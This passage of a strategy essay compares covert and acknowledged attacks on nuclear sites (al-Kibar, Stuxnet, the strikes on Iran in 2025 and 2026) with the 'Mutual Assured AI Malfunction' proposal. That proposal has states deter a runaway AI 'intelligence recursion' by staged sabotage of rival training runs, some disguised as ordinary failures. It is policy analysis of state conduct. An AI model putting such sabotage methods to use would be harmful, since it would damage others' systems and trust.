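Assad had other reasons to hold back. He had avoided direct military action against Israel during its 2006 war with Hezbollah. By Israeli accounts, his air defences did not fire any missiles at the attacking planes, which probably discouraged him from starting a war. A reprisal would also have drawn attention to the reactor, a violation he wanted to hide, even if Israel had boasted about the strike.

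The American disclosure of April 2008 helps test whether secrecy about the reactor was all that kept Assad from retaliating. If it was, the disclosure should have put him under pressure to act. He still did not retaliate, and the indirect talks continued until December, when Syria and Turkey withdrew over Israel's war in Gaza. This suggests secrecy was not the only thing restraining him. The test is imperfect because seven months had passed since the strike, Israel still had not claimed it, and Olmert had agreed to the disclosure because the danger seemed to be over.

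The strongest evidence that silence mattered is how seriously Israeli leaders took the risk of war. Barak, then defence minister, wanted to delay the strike so that the army could prepare for Syrian retaliation, and the cabinet's resolution explicitly mentioned the possibility of war. Olmert followed the raid from an underground command centre that would have served as his bunker. These leaders knew Syria well and thought that claiming credit could push Assad to retaliate. But they had formed that view before the strike, and Makovsky's account of Assad's thinking comes mainly from the officials behind the plan.

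## Attacks on Iran's enrichment plants: Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes

Osirak and al-Kibar were in different countries, which may explain many of the differences between the two cases. Iran allows a closer comparison, because its enemies secretly sabotaged one programme for years and then bombed it openly. The programme enriches uranium, using thousands of fast-spinning tubes called centrifuges to raise the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. That share is under 1% in natural uranium, a few per cent in fuel for a power station and about 90% in material for a bomb.

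### Stuxnet at Natanz

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz relied on a centrifuge called the IR-1, which often broke even without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA thought that as many as a tenth could fail in a year. A saboteur could therefore break many more before the engineers suspected anything other than faults in their own work.

Stuxnet took over the Siemens controllers that set the speed of the centrifuge motors. These controllers had no internet connection, so an employee may have unknowingly carried the malware in on a removable drive. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes the attack sequence that researchers understood best. The malware accelerated the centrifuges for 15 minutes, from about 1,064 turns a second towards 1,410, close to the speed at which the aluminium rotor flies apart. It waited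 about 27 days, slowed the machines for 50 minutes, waited another 27 days and began again. It also switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

The centrifuges probably never reached 1,410 turns per second. Stuxnet sped them up by about 0.35 turns per second every second, or about 317 over 15 minutes, so a centrifuge that started at 1,064 would have reached about 1,381. Vibration could still have broken the rotor at that speed. But short attacks a month apart look more like a plan to cause a long run of puzzling failures than to wreck the plant at once.

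In November 2009 IAEA inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges at Natanz. By the following February Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades (groups of 164 linked centrifuges) in one section of the plant. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines around that time, more in a few months than would normally break in a year. They inferred this from the inspectors' counts, and they could not confirm that Natanz had the motor equipment Stuxnet searched for. Langner accepts in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017), a forensic study of the code, that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a completely different cause. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose that winter, though it stayed far below the machines' theoretical capacity.

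### What Iran learned, and when

An earlier version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). This version closed valves in six of a section's 18 cascades, which could damage many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. Security researchers identified Stuxnet in mid-2010. Iran may therefore have blamed the damage on bad luck or bad workmanship for as long as two and a half years, although nobody has established exactly when its engineers realized it was sabotage.

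Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that "Westerners" had sent a virus more than a year earlier and that Iranian vigilance had stopped it from doing harm. Six days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said the attackers had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges.

Outsiders misread the evidence too. Albright and colleagues cited a 2008 interview to show that IR-1 centrifuges had broken unusually often before Stuxnet arrived. If the earlier version of Stuxnet was already active, sabotage may have caused some of those breakages.

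Until its discovery, Stuxnet gave Iran no reason to suspect an attack. Iran did know that other governments objected to its enrichment, because the UN Security Council had been imposing sanctions over it since 2006. As in the model of unnoticed attacks, the demand to stop came through open pressure, but Iran kept enriching.

Once the malware was public, Iran could infer that its attackers knew details of the plant's equipment that Iran had never declared to the IAEA, had worked on the operation for years, and had chosen sabotage over bombing. But Iran couldn't tell which activities would bring another attack, or what it would have to do to make the attacks stop. In June 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together, under a programme that George W. Bush began and Barack Obama accelerated. Neither government officially confirmed the report,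 so neither ever attached a demand or a limit to the operation.

Iran's leaders did not use the report to start a public confrontation. The next month their officials met American officials for secret talks in Oman, according to ABC News' *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026), and in 2015 Iran and the world powers agreed to limit enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. An American admission would probably have made those talks harder to defend in Tehran, though this is a guess, since Iran's leaders never faced that situation.

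In the years after Stuxnet, American officials blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco, but Iran denied responsibility. Possible motives include revenge for Stuxnet and for new financial sanctions.

### Unclaimed explosions and 60% enrichment

In July 2020 an explosion badly damaged a centrifuge production plant at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. A second attack hit the site on 11 April 2021, five days after Iran and the United States had begun indirect talks in Vienna. Israel was again the likely attacker but made no official claim in either case. On 16 April Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, the highest level it had ever reached and a short technical step from the 90% needed for a bomb.

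Iran held back from military retaliation, but its reply was still a serious escalation because it brought Iran closer to a bomb, which the saboteurs presumably wanted to prevent. Iran may have already been planning the move as leverage for the Vienna talks, since five days is a short time to make such a decision. Even so, State B might similarly respond to a suspicious failure in its cluster by doubling its spending on training, which would leave State A worse off even if neither side fired a shot.

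### The announced strikes of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked nuclear, military and strategic sites across Iran and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. The attack came after a deadline set by the Trump administration had lapsed and before a planned sixth round of talks between Iran and the United States (The National, 2025). Israel's government announced the campaign at once. It said it aimed to "degrade, destroy, and remove" the threat of an Iranian weapon, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report* (2025). Iran could not tell from this aim how long the bombing would last or which targets Israel would leave alone.

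The United States joined in for one night, when seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 of the heaviest American bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Flawed War Powers Report on Iran* calls this the first direct American military attack on Iranian territory. Washington hid the operation until it was over, sending decoy bombers over the Pacific and notifying Congress only after the aircraft were out of danger, but then publicised almost everything about it.

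Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed reporters the next morning. Much of the briefing concerned the operation's limits, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025). Hegseth said the United States had not targeted Iranian troops or the Iranian people, that the mission "was not and has not been about regime change", and that its scope was "intentionally limited". He urged Iran to negotiate and give up enrichment. He also repeated Trump's warning that the United States would meet any retaliation with far greater force.

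In his formal notice to Congress, *Letter to Congressional Leaders on United States Military Operations in Iran*, Trump (2025) again described the strike as limited in scope and purpose. Manes (2025) pointed out in *White House Releases Letter Notifying Congress of Iran Strikes* that one stated reason for the limits was to reduce the risk of escalation.

The Trump administration was less consistent than these statements suggest. On the day of Hegseth's briefing, Trump asked on social media why there wouldn't be a regime change if Iran's rulers could not make the country great again. Hegseth also said that the limits did not restrict America's ability to respond. Iran's leaders had to decide whether to believe Hegseth's denial that the United States wanted to overthrow them or take Trump's post seriously.

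Private messages may have helped Iranian officials decide how to respond. Hegseth confirmed that the United States was sending Iran public and private messages through several channels, but he did not disclose what the private ones contained. American news reports that weekend said Washington had told Tehran that it planned no further strikes and was not seeking regime change. If so, the private messages mostly repeated the public ones. They would have been useful because they left out the boasting and the threat, and because Iranian officials could ask questions.

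Officials also disagreed about the damage, which affected what Iran could infer from the strike about American intentions. Trump said the United States had obliterated the programme, and his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Iran would have to rebuild all three sites entirely. Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025) reported that Caine was more reserved at a second briefing on 26 June. IAEA head Rafael Grossi thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months, according to Iran International's *Tehran could resume enriching uranium in a matter of months, Grossi says* (2025). Claiming total success gave Trump a good reason to stop, because it implied there was nothing left to bomb. But if Grossi was right, that reason would last only until Iran began to rebuild, and Iran's leaders could work that out.

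### A reply with advance notice

On 23 June Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. Its Supreme National Security Council said it had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs on the nuclear sites. Iran had warned of the attack, American forces had already moved many of their aircraft off the base, and nobody died. Trump called the response very weak, thanked Iran for its "early notice" and said that air defences had shot down all but one missile, which was heading somewhere harmless. The Pentagon later acknowledged that one missile had hit the base.

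Iran had two audiences. Its citizens and allies could see missiles flying at a famous American base, and Washington received a warning that kept its soldiers alive. Advance notice is a believable sign of restraint because a government that wanted a wider war would lose the advantage of surprise by giving it. Suppose American officials think Iran is equally likely to want to stop or to fight on, and expect it to give notice 80% of the time if it wants to stop but only 10% of the time if it wants to fight on. The warning then raises the probability that Iran wants to stop from 50% to 89%, but it is evidence only of what Iran wants that week.

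Iran's advance notice of its missile attack also gave Trump a way out of his own threat. He had publicly and explicitly promised far greater force if Iran retaliated, which in Fearon's theory tied his hands. But the attack killed no Americans, so he could treat it as a gesture that didn't count, and he ended the exchange. This supports Snyder and Borghard's view that leaders usually find a way around their commitments, and it suggests that the target of a threat can help them do so.

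Trump then publicly thanked Iran for the warning, which revealed that its missile attack was partly staged. Carson's theory would not predict this disclosure. Iran's leaders still stopped, perhaps because they could control how Iran's press covered the attack.

Iran had retaliated in a similar way before. In January 2020, after an American drone strike killed Qasem Soleimani, Iran warned Iraq's government shortly before firing missiles at Iraqi bases that housed American troops. No Americans died, but ABC News notes that more than 100 suffered traumatic brain injuries. The same day, Iranian forces expecting a counterattack shot down a Ukrainian passenger plane, reportedly mistaking it for a cruise missile, and killed all 176 people on board. A warning can reduce deaths from the strike itself, but it does little to prevent mistakes by nervous air defence crews.

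### How the firing stopped

On the evening of 23 June, Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran that he and Qatar had mediated. It took effect the next day, and both countries broke it within hours. Trump publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home, and the ceasefire held after that.

The governments disagreed about what they had accepted. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Press TV (2025), an Iranian state broadcaster, that Iran had not negotiated a truce. He said Israel had signalled that it would hold its fire if Iran did, and that Iran had agreed to stop only if Israel stopped unconditionally. He said elsewhere that Iran's missiles had forced its enemies to propose a ceasefire, according to Iran International's *Iran says its missile attacks forced Israel into ceasefire* (2025). Trump could say that he had destroyed the nuclear programme, and Netanyahu that he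 had removed a threat to Israel's existence.

Each leader could therefore stop without admitting defeat. Public statements described how far each attack went, and private contacts let each side check that the other did not intend to go further. But an arrangement that everyone could call a victory contained very little. Araghchi's version covered only the shooting and left open whether Iran could enrich uranium, whether inspectors would return, and what would justify another strike.

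Signals may also have mattered less than this account implies. Netanyahu said on 22 June that Israel was "very, very close" to achieving its aims, and unnamed Israeli defence officials expected to finish within a few days. Israel may have stopped partly because it had already hit most of its intended targets.

### From the ceasefire to a wider war

The ceasefire lasted just over eight months. Iran kept IAEA inspectors out of the bombed sites, and in September 2025 the UN restored its sanctions on Iran. In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of anti-government protesters, and the United States began its largest military build-up in the region since the invasion of Iraq. Araghchi warned that Iran would not repeat its restraint of June 2025. In an article quoted by The Jerusalem Post, he wrote that if Iran were attacked again, its forces would have "no qualms about firing back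 with everything we have".

On 28 February 2026, during another round of negotiations, the United States and Israel attacked military, government and infrastructure sites across Iran. Trump announced "major combat operations" (Shalvey, El-Bawab and Deliso 2026, *Iran live updates*). The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump called on Iranians to overthrow their government. In his notice to Congress, he referred to terrorism and Iran's military capabilities as well as nuclear weapons (Manes 2026, *White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress*). He wrote that he could not yet know the full scope or duration of the operations. The Department of War published a Pentagon briefing that included the claim that this was not a "so-called regime-change war" but that "the regime sure did change".

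Iran replied within hours and gave no warning comparable to the one before its attack on Al Udeid. It fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at cities in the Gulf states, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. On 1 March an undetected drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) reports that Army investigators called Iran's opening attacks on American bases "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II".

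Attempts to end this war have failed so far. A ceasefire in April was followed by an American blockade of Iran's ports. According to WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), Trump signed a memorandum on 17 June under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and could sell its oil freely. Nine days later American forces struck Iranian targets after a drone attack on shipping, and in July the ceasefire collapsed. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Iran's Secret Plan to Escalate the War*, Iran's hard-line leaders thought the memorandum was probably an attempt to buy time for a bigger attack, and they used the summer to prepare for more fighting. On 1 September Iran's president offered to return to the June terms if Washington did the same, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

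By early December 2026 the United States was no longer seeking a deal, and Iran was refusing to reopen the strait until its opponents met seven conditions. The American navy had turned back 163 vessels. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

### Whether the limits of June 2025 held

The limits that each side set in June 2025 ended that exchange but not the dispute over Iran's programme, and the war that began in February 2026 breached all of them.

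| Attack | Did the attacker admit it? | Limits the attacker announced | Iran's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stuxnet, about 2007 to 2010** | No | None | Played down the damage and kept enriching |
| **Natanz explosions, 2020 and 2021** | No | None | Blamed Israel, and after the second attack enriched to 60% |
| **US strikes, June 2025** | Yes | Three nuclear sites, no attacks on troops, no regime change | 14 missiles at one base, with advance notice |
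| **US and Israeli strikes, from February 2026** | Yes | None that lasted, with scope and duration left open | Missiles and drones across the region, and a closed strait |

Iran never answered an unclaimed attack on its enrichment plants with missiles, so the table seems to favour hidden force. But those attacks were also smaller, killed few people or none, and came when Iran's allies, above all Hezbollah, were much stronger. The two admitted American attacks make a cleaner comparison, because the same president attacked the same country twice in eight months and took credit both times. Iran's replies were very different, and admission can't explain that difference. The scale of the second attack and the killing of Khamenei probably explain most of it, although Iran's experience of the first attack may have contributed.

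Araghchi's warning suggests how. Iran had held back in June 2025 and eight months later faced a much larger attack. A government in that position could reasonably conclude that restraint had made it look like an easy target. Araghchi may have written the article only to deter an attack, in which case it is weak evidence of what Iran's leaders had learned. But once the attack came, Iran did roughly what he had said it would.

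The Americans may have drawn a similar lesson. Their bombers came home unharmed and Iran's missiles killed nobody, so a second attack may have looked less dangerous than it was. An announced strike that goes well could create the same moral hazard that Carson saw in secret interventions. No public evidence shows how much this influenced Trump, who was also responding to the killing of protesters and to pressure from Netanyahu for a joint strike on Iran's leadership.

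An attacker that says it has struck three sites and is finished hasn't committed itself to anything for the following year. In June 2025 Washington never said what Iran could do, short of giving up enrichment, to be safe from another attack. Araghchi asked at the time how Iran could trust further talks with a government whose ally had bombed Iran during the last ones, and the events of February 2026 strengthened his case.

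The strikes have also made any later promise by Iran harder to check. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to let inspectors back into the sites bombed in June 2025, as Al Bayan's *ترامب يترك مصير المواجهة مع إيران مفتوحاً.. وتحركات لمنع حرب جديدة* reported. They complained that the IAEA had been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for about a year and a half. Iran answered that while military threats continued, nobody could guarantee that its enemies wouldn't use the inspectors' information to plan new attacks.

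## Sabotage in stages under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Iran's opponents moved from hidden sabotage to announced air strikes over about eighteen years without ever publishing a plan to do so. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rival AI powers to settle the order of such steps in advance and make sure each side knows it. Their case for MAIM combines a prediction that states will sabotage any AI project that endangers them with advice on keeping such a standoff from turning into a war.

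They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. They think this could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

### The ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe five stages, and say roughly when a state would move from one to the next.

| Stage | What State A does | When A moves to this stage |
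|---|---|---|
| **Espionage** | Gathers information about State B's AI projects | At the start |
| **Covert sabotage** | Secretly degrades a training run or the equipment behind it | Once A knows what to target |
| **Overt cyberattack** | Visibly disrupts a data centre or its power supply | When staying hidden becomes too limiting |
| **Physical strike** | Damages or destroys data centres | When cyberattacks fail |
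| **Wider hostilities** | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | In dire circumstances |

"Overt" in this ladder means that B can see the disruption, whether or not A admits causing it. A could go from spying to bombing a data centre and deny everything, because no stage requires an admission. The ladder therefore leaves out the line that Carson thinks governments watch most closely. Its stages change where B can first see the damage, where force becomes physical, and where attacks spread beyond AI. The last two are the kind of conspicuous limit that Schelling and Kahn had in mind.

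A moves to the next stage mainly because its previous attack failed, whatever B has done in the meantime. This is a problem if B never noticed that attack. Suppose A has quietly sabotaged two training runs, both of which recovered, and then openly disrupts the cluster. A's leaders would see this as a measured third step, while B's leaders, unaware of the first two, would think A had attacked without warning.

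### The case for starting covertly

Hendrycks and colleagues would rather states improve their cyberattacks than rely on missiles. Because sabotage can be mistaken for the ordinary unpredictability of training, it can badly disrupt a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout". They regard physical strikes as a last resort that states will probably not need. The muted reaction to the al-Kibar strike gives some support to the claim about fallout, although Syria's own wish for secrecy contributed to that reaction.

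A government would also find hidden sabotage the easiest stage to approve. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on AI developers, and cyber commands little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), states already treat cyberattacks as normal but regard missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects as far outside the rules. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything.

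Starting with mild attacks gives B a chance to back down before anything worse happens and lets A find out whether mild attacks are enough. David Abecassis makes both points in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that worries about humans losing control of AI. He is otherwise critical of the proposal.

The same reasoning leads to odd advice about security. Delaney lists stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity among the measures that a supporter of MAIM might favour. A has less reason to bomb B's cluster if it can still hack it.

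Tabletop exercises give some idea of how a long covert stage might go. Abecassis reports that in two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects slowed but continued, and the situation stayed stable. He had not yet seen a game in which any sabotage, including physical strikes, halted AI development. He warns that the sample is small, and players in an exercise risk nothing. If governments behaved the same way, hidden sabotage might help them avoid a war, but it wouldn't persuade anyone to give up a project.

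### An attack that passes for a fault

Hendrycks and colleagues also say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know of it and know that the other does too. Otherwise, one side might misread an attack and escalate needlessly. But Hendrycks and colleagues value some attacks because they look like ordinary training failures, and an attack can't deter a rival who mistakes it for a fault.

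The best reply is that deterrence doesn't have to rest on any single act. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, suggests in *AI Safety Newsletter #49* that the threat of intervention alone could be enough. B might hold back because it knows that A can sabotage its training runs and has said that it will, even if B can never tell which failures A caused.

In an invented example, one in five of B's large training runs fails by accident. B doesn't know whether A has a working sabotage programme, but if A has one, it ruins three-quarters of the runs that would otherwise succeed. A run costs half of what success is worth, so B starts one only if it expects at least a 50% chance of success.

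| How likely B thinks it is that A has a programme | Chance of success B expects at first | Chance B expects after one unexplained failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78% | 73% |
| 30% | 62% | 42% |

If B has hardly considered sabotage, it treats the failure as bad luck and tries again. But if B takes A's threat seriously, the same failure raises its suspicion of sabotage from 30% to 63%, and it stops. It does so even though no investigator has found anything and A has admitted nothing beyond its general policy.

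So the reply works if A has already made B take the threat seriously. But it brings back the problem that common knowledge was supposed to solve, because B would draw the same conclusion from an accident. A's threat also weakens if A doesn't carry it out, because B's suspicion drops from 30% to about 10% if its run succeeds.

B also needs to know which projects A won't sabotage. If B thinks A might sabotage any large training run, it gains nothing by choosing a less dangerous one. A therefore has to state in its announced policy what it will leave alone, and keep to that policy.

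### What deterrence would require

Abecassis tested MAIM against seven conditions that he drew partly from earlier work on deterrence by Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation.

| Condition | How MAIM does, according to Abecassis |
|---|---|
| **The rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line** | Doubtful, because ordinary progress in programming also advances automated AI research |
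| **The deterrer can monitor the line** | Poorly, because even developers can't predict what their next model will do |
| **The deterrer can communicate the line clearly** | Poorly, because the paper doesn't define it precisely |
| **The deterrer is believed able to act** | Partly, because sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| **The deterrer is believed willing to act** | In doubt for open attacks, though climbing a ladder may help |
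| **The threat outweighs what the rival hopes to gain** | Questionable, because a delay is a small price next to world dominance |
| **The rival responds to costs and benefits** | Uncertain, because fear or ambition may lead leaders to accept unusual risks |

A disguised attack does little for most of these conditions. B can't learn from it where the red line is, and must eventually discover the sabotage to see that A is able and willing to act. An admission would help clarify the red line and show A's willingness to act, but it would not help with monitoring.

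Monitoring also creates a circular problem. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections of each other's projects. Abecassis objects that the threat needs a line A can monitor, and A can't monitor it until B lets inspectors in. To avoid this, A might have to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, also argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues allow.

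Abecassis also distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will end up worse off even if the project succeeds. Sabotaging a training run is denial, which is usually less escalatory. But Abecassis thinks sabotage would only delay a determined state, which could resume from its last good copy of the model. He points out that Stuxnet, which the MAIM proposal cites as a precedent, probably broke only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A would then have to threaten punishment, which takes it to the top of the escalation ladder.

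A can stay hidden as long as denial is enough, because a ruined run sets B back even if B does not know who ruined it. Once A relies on punishment, it has to be identifiable, because punishment works only if B knows who is punishing it and what would make the punishment stop.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a simpler objection in their RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state loses its project whether it obeys the threat and halts or defies the threat and is attacked. Since the losses are nearly the same, it may as well try. In the example above, the threat can work when the run costs half of what success is worth, because B has a reason not to waste the money. The objection holds when success is worth twenty times what the run costs. B should then go ahead at any chance of success above 5%, so even the suspicious B, with a 42% chance, carries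 on. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the prize as something close to world domination, which strengthens the objection.

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the upper stages of the ladder are credible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, cites their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This weakens the lower stages too, because a mild attack works as a warning only if B believes that a worse one could follow. He also cites their fear that both sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity for a moment of danger nobody can define, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

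The target can also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might then decide that an American lead in AI was less dangerous than sabotaging it. They suggest that the United States could also commit itself in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. A commenter defending MAIM under their article concedes that this would be a plausible but destabilising way to undermine it. If A had publicly promised to sabotage a recursion and B had promised to retaliate, both would have tied their hands, and they could end up in the lock-in that leads to war in Fearon's model.

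### The authors' reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answered in September 2025 that many of these complaints are really about the race to superintelligence. They argued that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack each other with or without MAIM, and that their proposals, such as agreed escalation ladders, inspections and talks about red lines, would at least make such attacks more predictable. They have a point, since it would be unfair to compare MAIM with a peaceful world that isn't available. But they have to show that the ladder itself makes attacks more predictable, and it's hard to see how its covert stage does so.

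They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation. On their account, a state disrupts a dangerous project because of what it might become, so nobody has to absorb a first strike and identify the attacker before responding. They add that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who would carry it out. This is correct for denial, as in the example of the two Bs. It is less convincing for the rest of their argument, in which states escalate their attacks to express growing discomfort and show that they are prepared to go further. B can't tell how far an unknown attacker will go, or negotiate with it. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because Russia has little chance of competing in AI, so the United States could offer China a deal to stop attacks that came from Russia.

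Hendrycks and Khoja say that a recursion is already a usable red line, and that deterrence can work with vaguer ones. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This example is weaker support than it seems, because everyone would recognise an attack on the grid as an attack, and the only uncertainty is how destructive it must be to bring a nuclear response. With a training run, it is unclear whether B has done anything wrong at all.

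Hendrycks himself has been vague about what would trigger MAIM. When a Lawfare interviewer suggested that a system with superintelligent skill at hacking or designing biological weapons would be enough, he answered that it would depend.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that, if all else fails, the early attacks can themselves signal to B that it has crossed a line. Delaney similarly argues that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, leaving time to negotiate before a full war. A visible attack might well have this effect. But to send that signal in the early stages, A has to attack openly or tell B privately what it did, and either choice gives up some of the protection that made starting covertly attractive.

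Which stages A can use also depends on how much time it has. Abecassis worries that a recursion could finish before rivals could respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. Suppose it takes six months. If B's engineers need two months to work out that a failed run was sabotage, and the two governments exchange messages for another month, A still has three months for stronger measures. If it takes eight weeks, A can't wait to see whether B has understood a hidden attack, and would have to begin with one that B couldn't miss.

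Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to prevent superintelligence. A rival that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Its refusal to negotiate would also confirm its intentions, and other states could then justifiably consider "sober next steps". The point about costs seems reasonable, but a rival that hardens its data centres might only be afraid of being attacked. The two motives look the same from outside, which is how security competitions between states often get worse.

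MAIM's proponents compare it to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which they described as "ongoing" in September 2025. The wider war that began five months later gives little support to the idea that escalating in stages leads to a stable stopping point, although Iran, unlike China, was much weaker than its attackers and had no nuclear weapons to make them cautious.

Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate gives rough numbers for a scenario in which China tries to stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone.

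1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States succeeds (about 70%).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance of the outcome that MAIM predicts. The same figures imply a chance of about 17% that China's sabotage does real damage and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The United States could instead move the work underground or strike back. These are one researcher's judgments, and he notes that the premises are linked, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. But on his numbers, two in five cases of serious sabotage don't end in the settlement that MAIM is meant to produce.

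### Whether any government has adopted it

As of late 2026, no government appears to have publicly adopted MAIM or announced which AI projects it would sabotage. The Center for AI Safety is still urging policymakers to implement the strategy. A government could have adopted a similar policy in secret, and disguised attacks could already be under way without outsiders knowing. But a secret policy couldn't deter anyone, since the best argument for hidden sabotage requires the rival to know the policy.

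Mazarr, writing after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, found that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Chinese experts, according to most reports, saw the competition as gradual and cared as much about applying AI as about having the best model. He acknowledges that this could change if one side suddenly feared strategic defeat.

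American statements since then have not moved towards MAIM. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion piece from September 2026, quotes Trump's remark that month that "whoever wins AI wins" and cites a November 2025 executive order that compares the task to the Manhattan Project. Trump is publicly describing something close to the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to punish, and he evidently doesn't expect the threat of sabotage to stop him. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* likens the two countries to drivers in a game of Chicken, each hoping that the other will swerve.

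Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that September, the two governments had made some progress by holding talks on AI and agreeing that humans should control nuclear weapons, according to *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The editorial urged them to add binding red lines on AI systems that improve themselves. Such red lines would give MAIM the agreed line it lacks, but the editorial proposed enforcing them through containment rules and safety audits and did not mention sabotage.

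MAIM's critics at RAND have proposed the opposite approach. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making America's AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to back the promise with better intelligence, continued investment and stronger defences. A public promise would at least give each leader something to lose by breaking it. But it would be hard to enforce against the covert stage of the ladder, because a state could use attacks that resemble ordinary failures and break the promise for years without anyone being able to prove it.

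## How AI infrastructure differs from a nuclear plant as a target

Much of the argument over MAIM relies on past attacks on nuclear sites, because governments have carried out several and none has publicly attacked a large training run. A training cluster resembles an enrichment plant in that both are costly buildings full of machines that break down on their own, and a rival may fear what either produces. But they differ in ways that affect whether silence would work as well for State A as it did for Israel after al-Kibar.

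| | Nuclear plants in Iraq, Syria and Iran | A large data centre in the United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner's weapons** | No nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons, and the means to hit the attacker's data centres |
| **What the public loses** | Nothing it uses | Possibly banking, payments and other online services |
| **Danger of bombing it once it is running** | Radioactive contamination | Nothing comparable |
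| **What survives the attack** | The scientists' knowledge | The same, and the trained model if a copy exists elsewhere |

### An opponent that can answer in kind

An acknowledged air strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state would risk nuclear retaliation, which Israel did not face when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back even though China did not yet have a bomb.

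Nuclear weapons also protect the attacker. State B might not retaliate for a small hack because a large reply could end in nuclear war, and State A could count on that restraint. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox, in which deterrence of nuclear war encourages smaller attacks.

Each side could also hit the other's data centres. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

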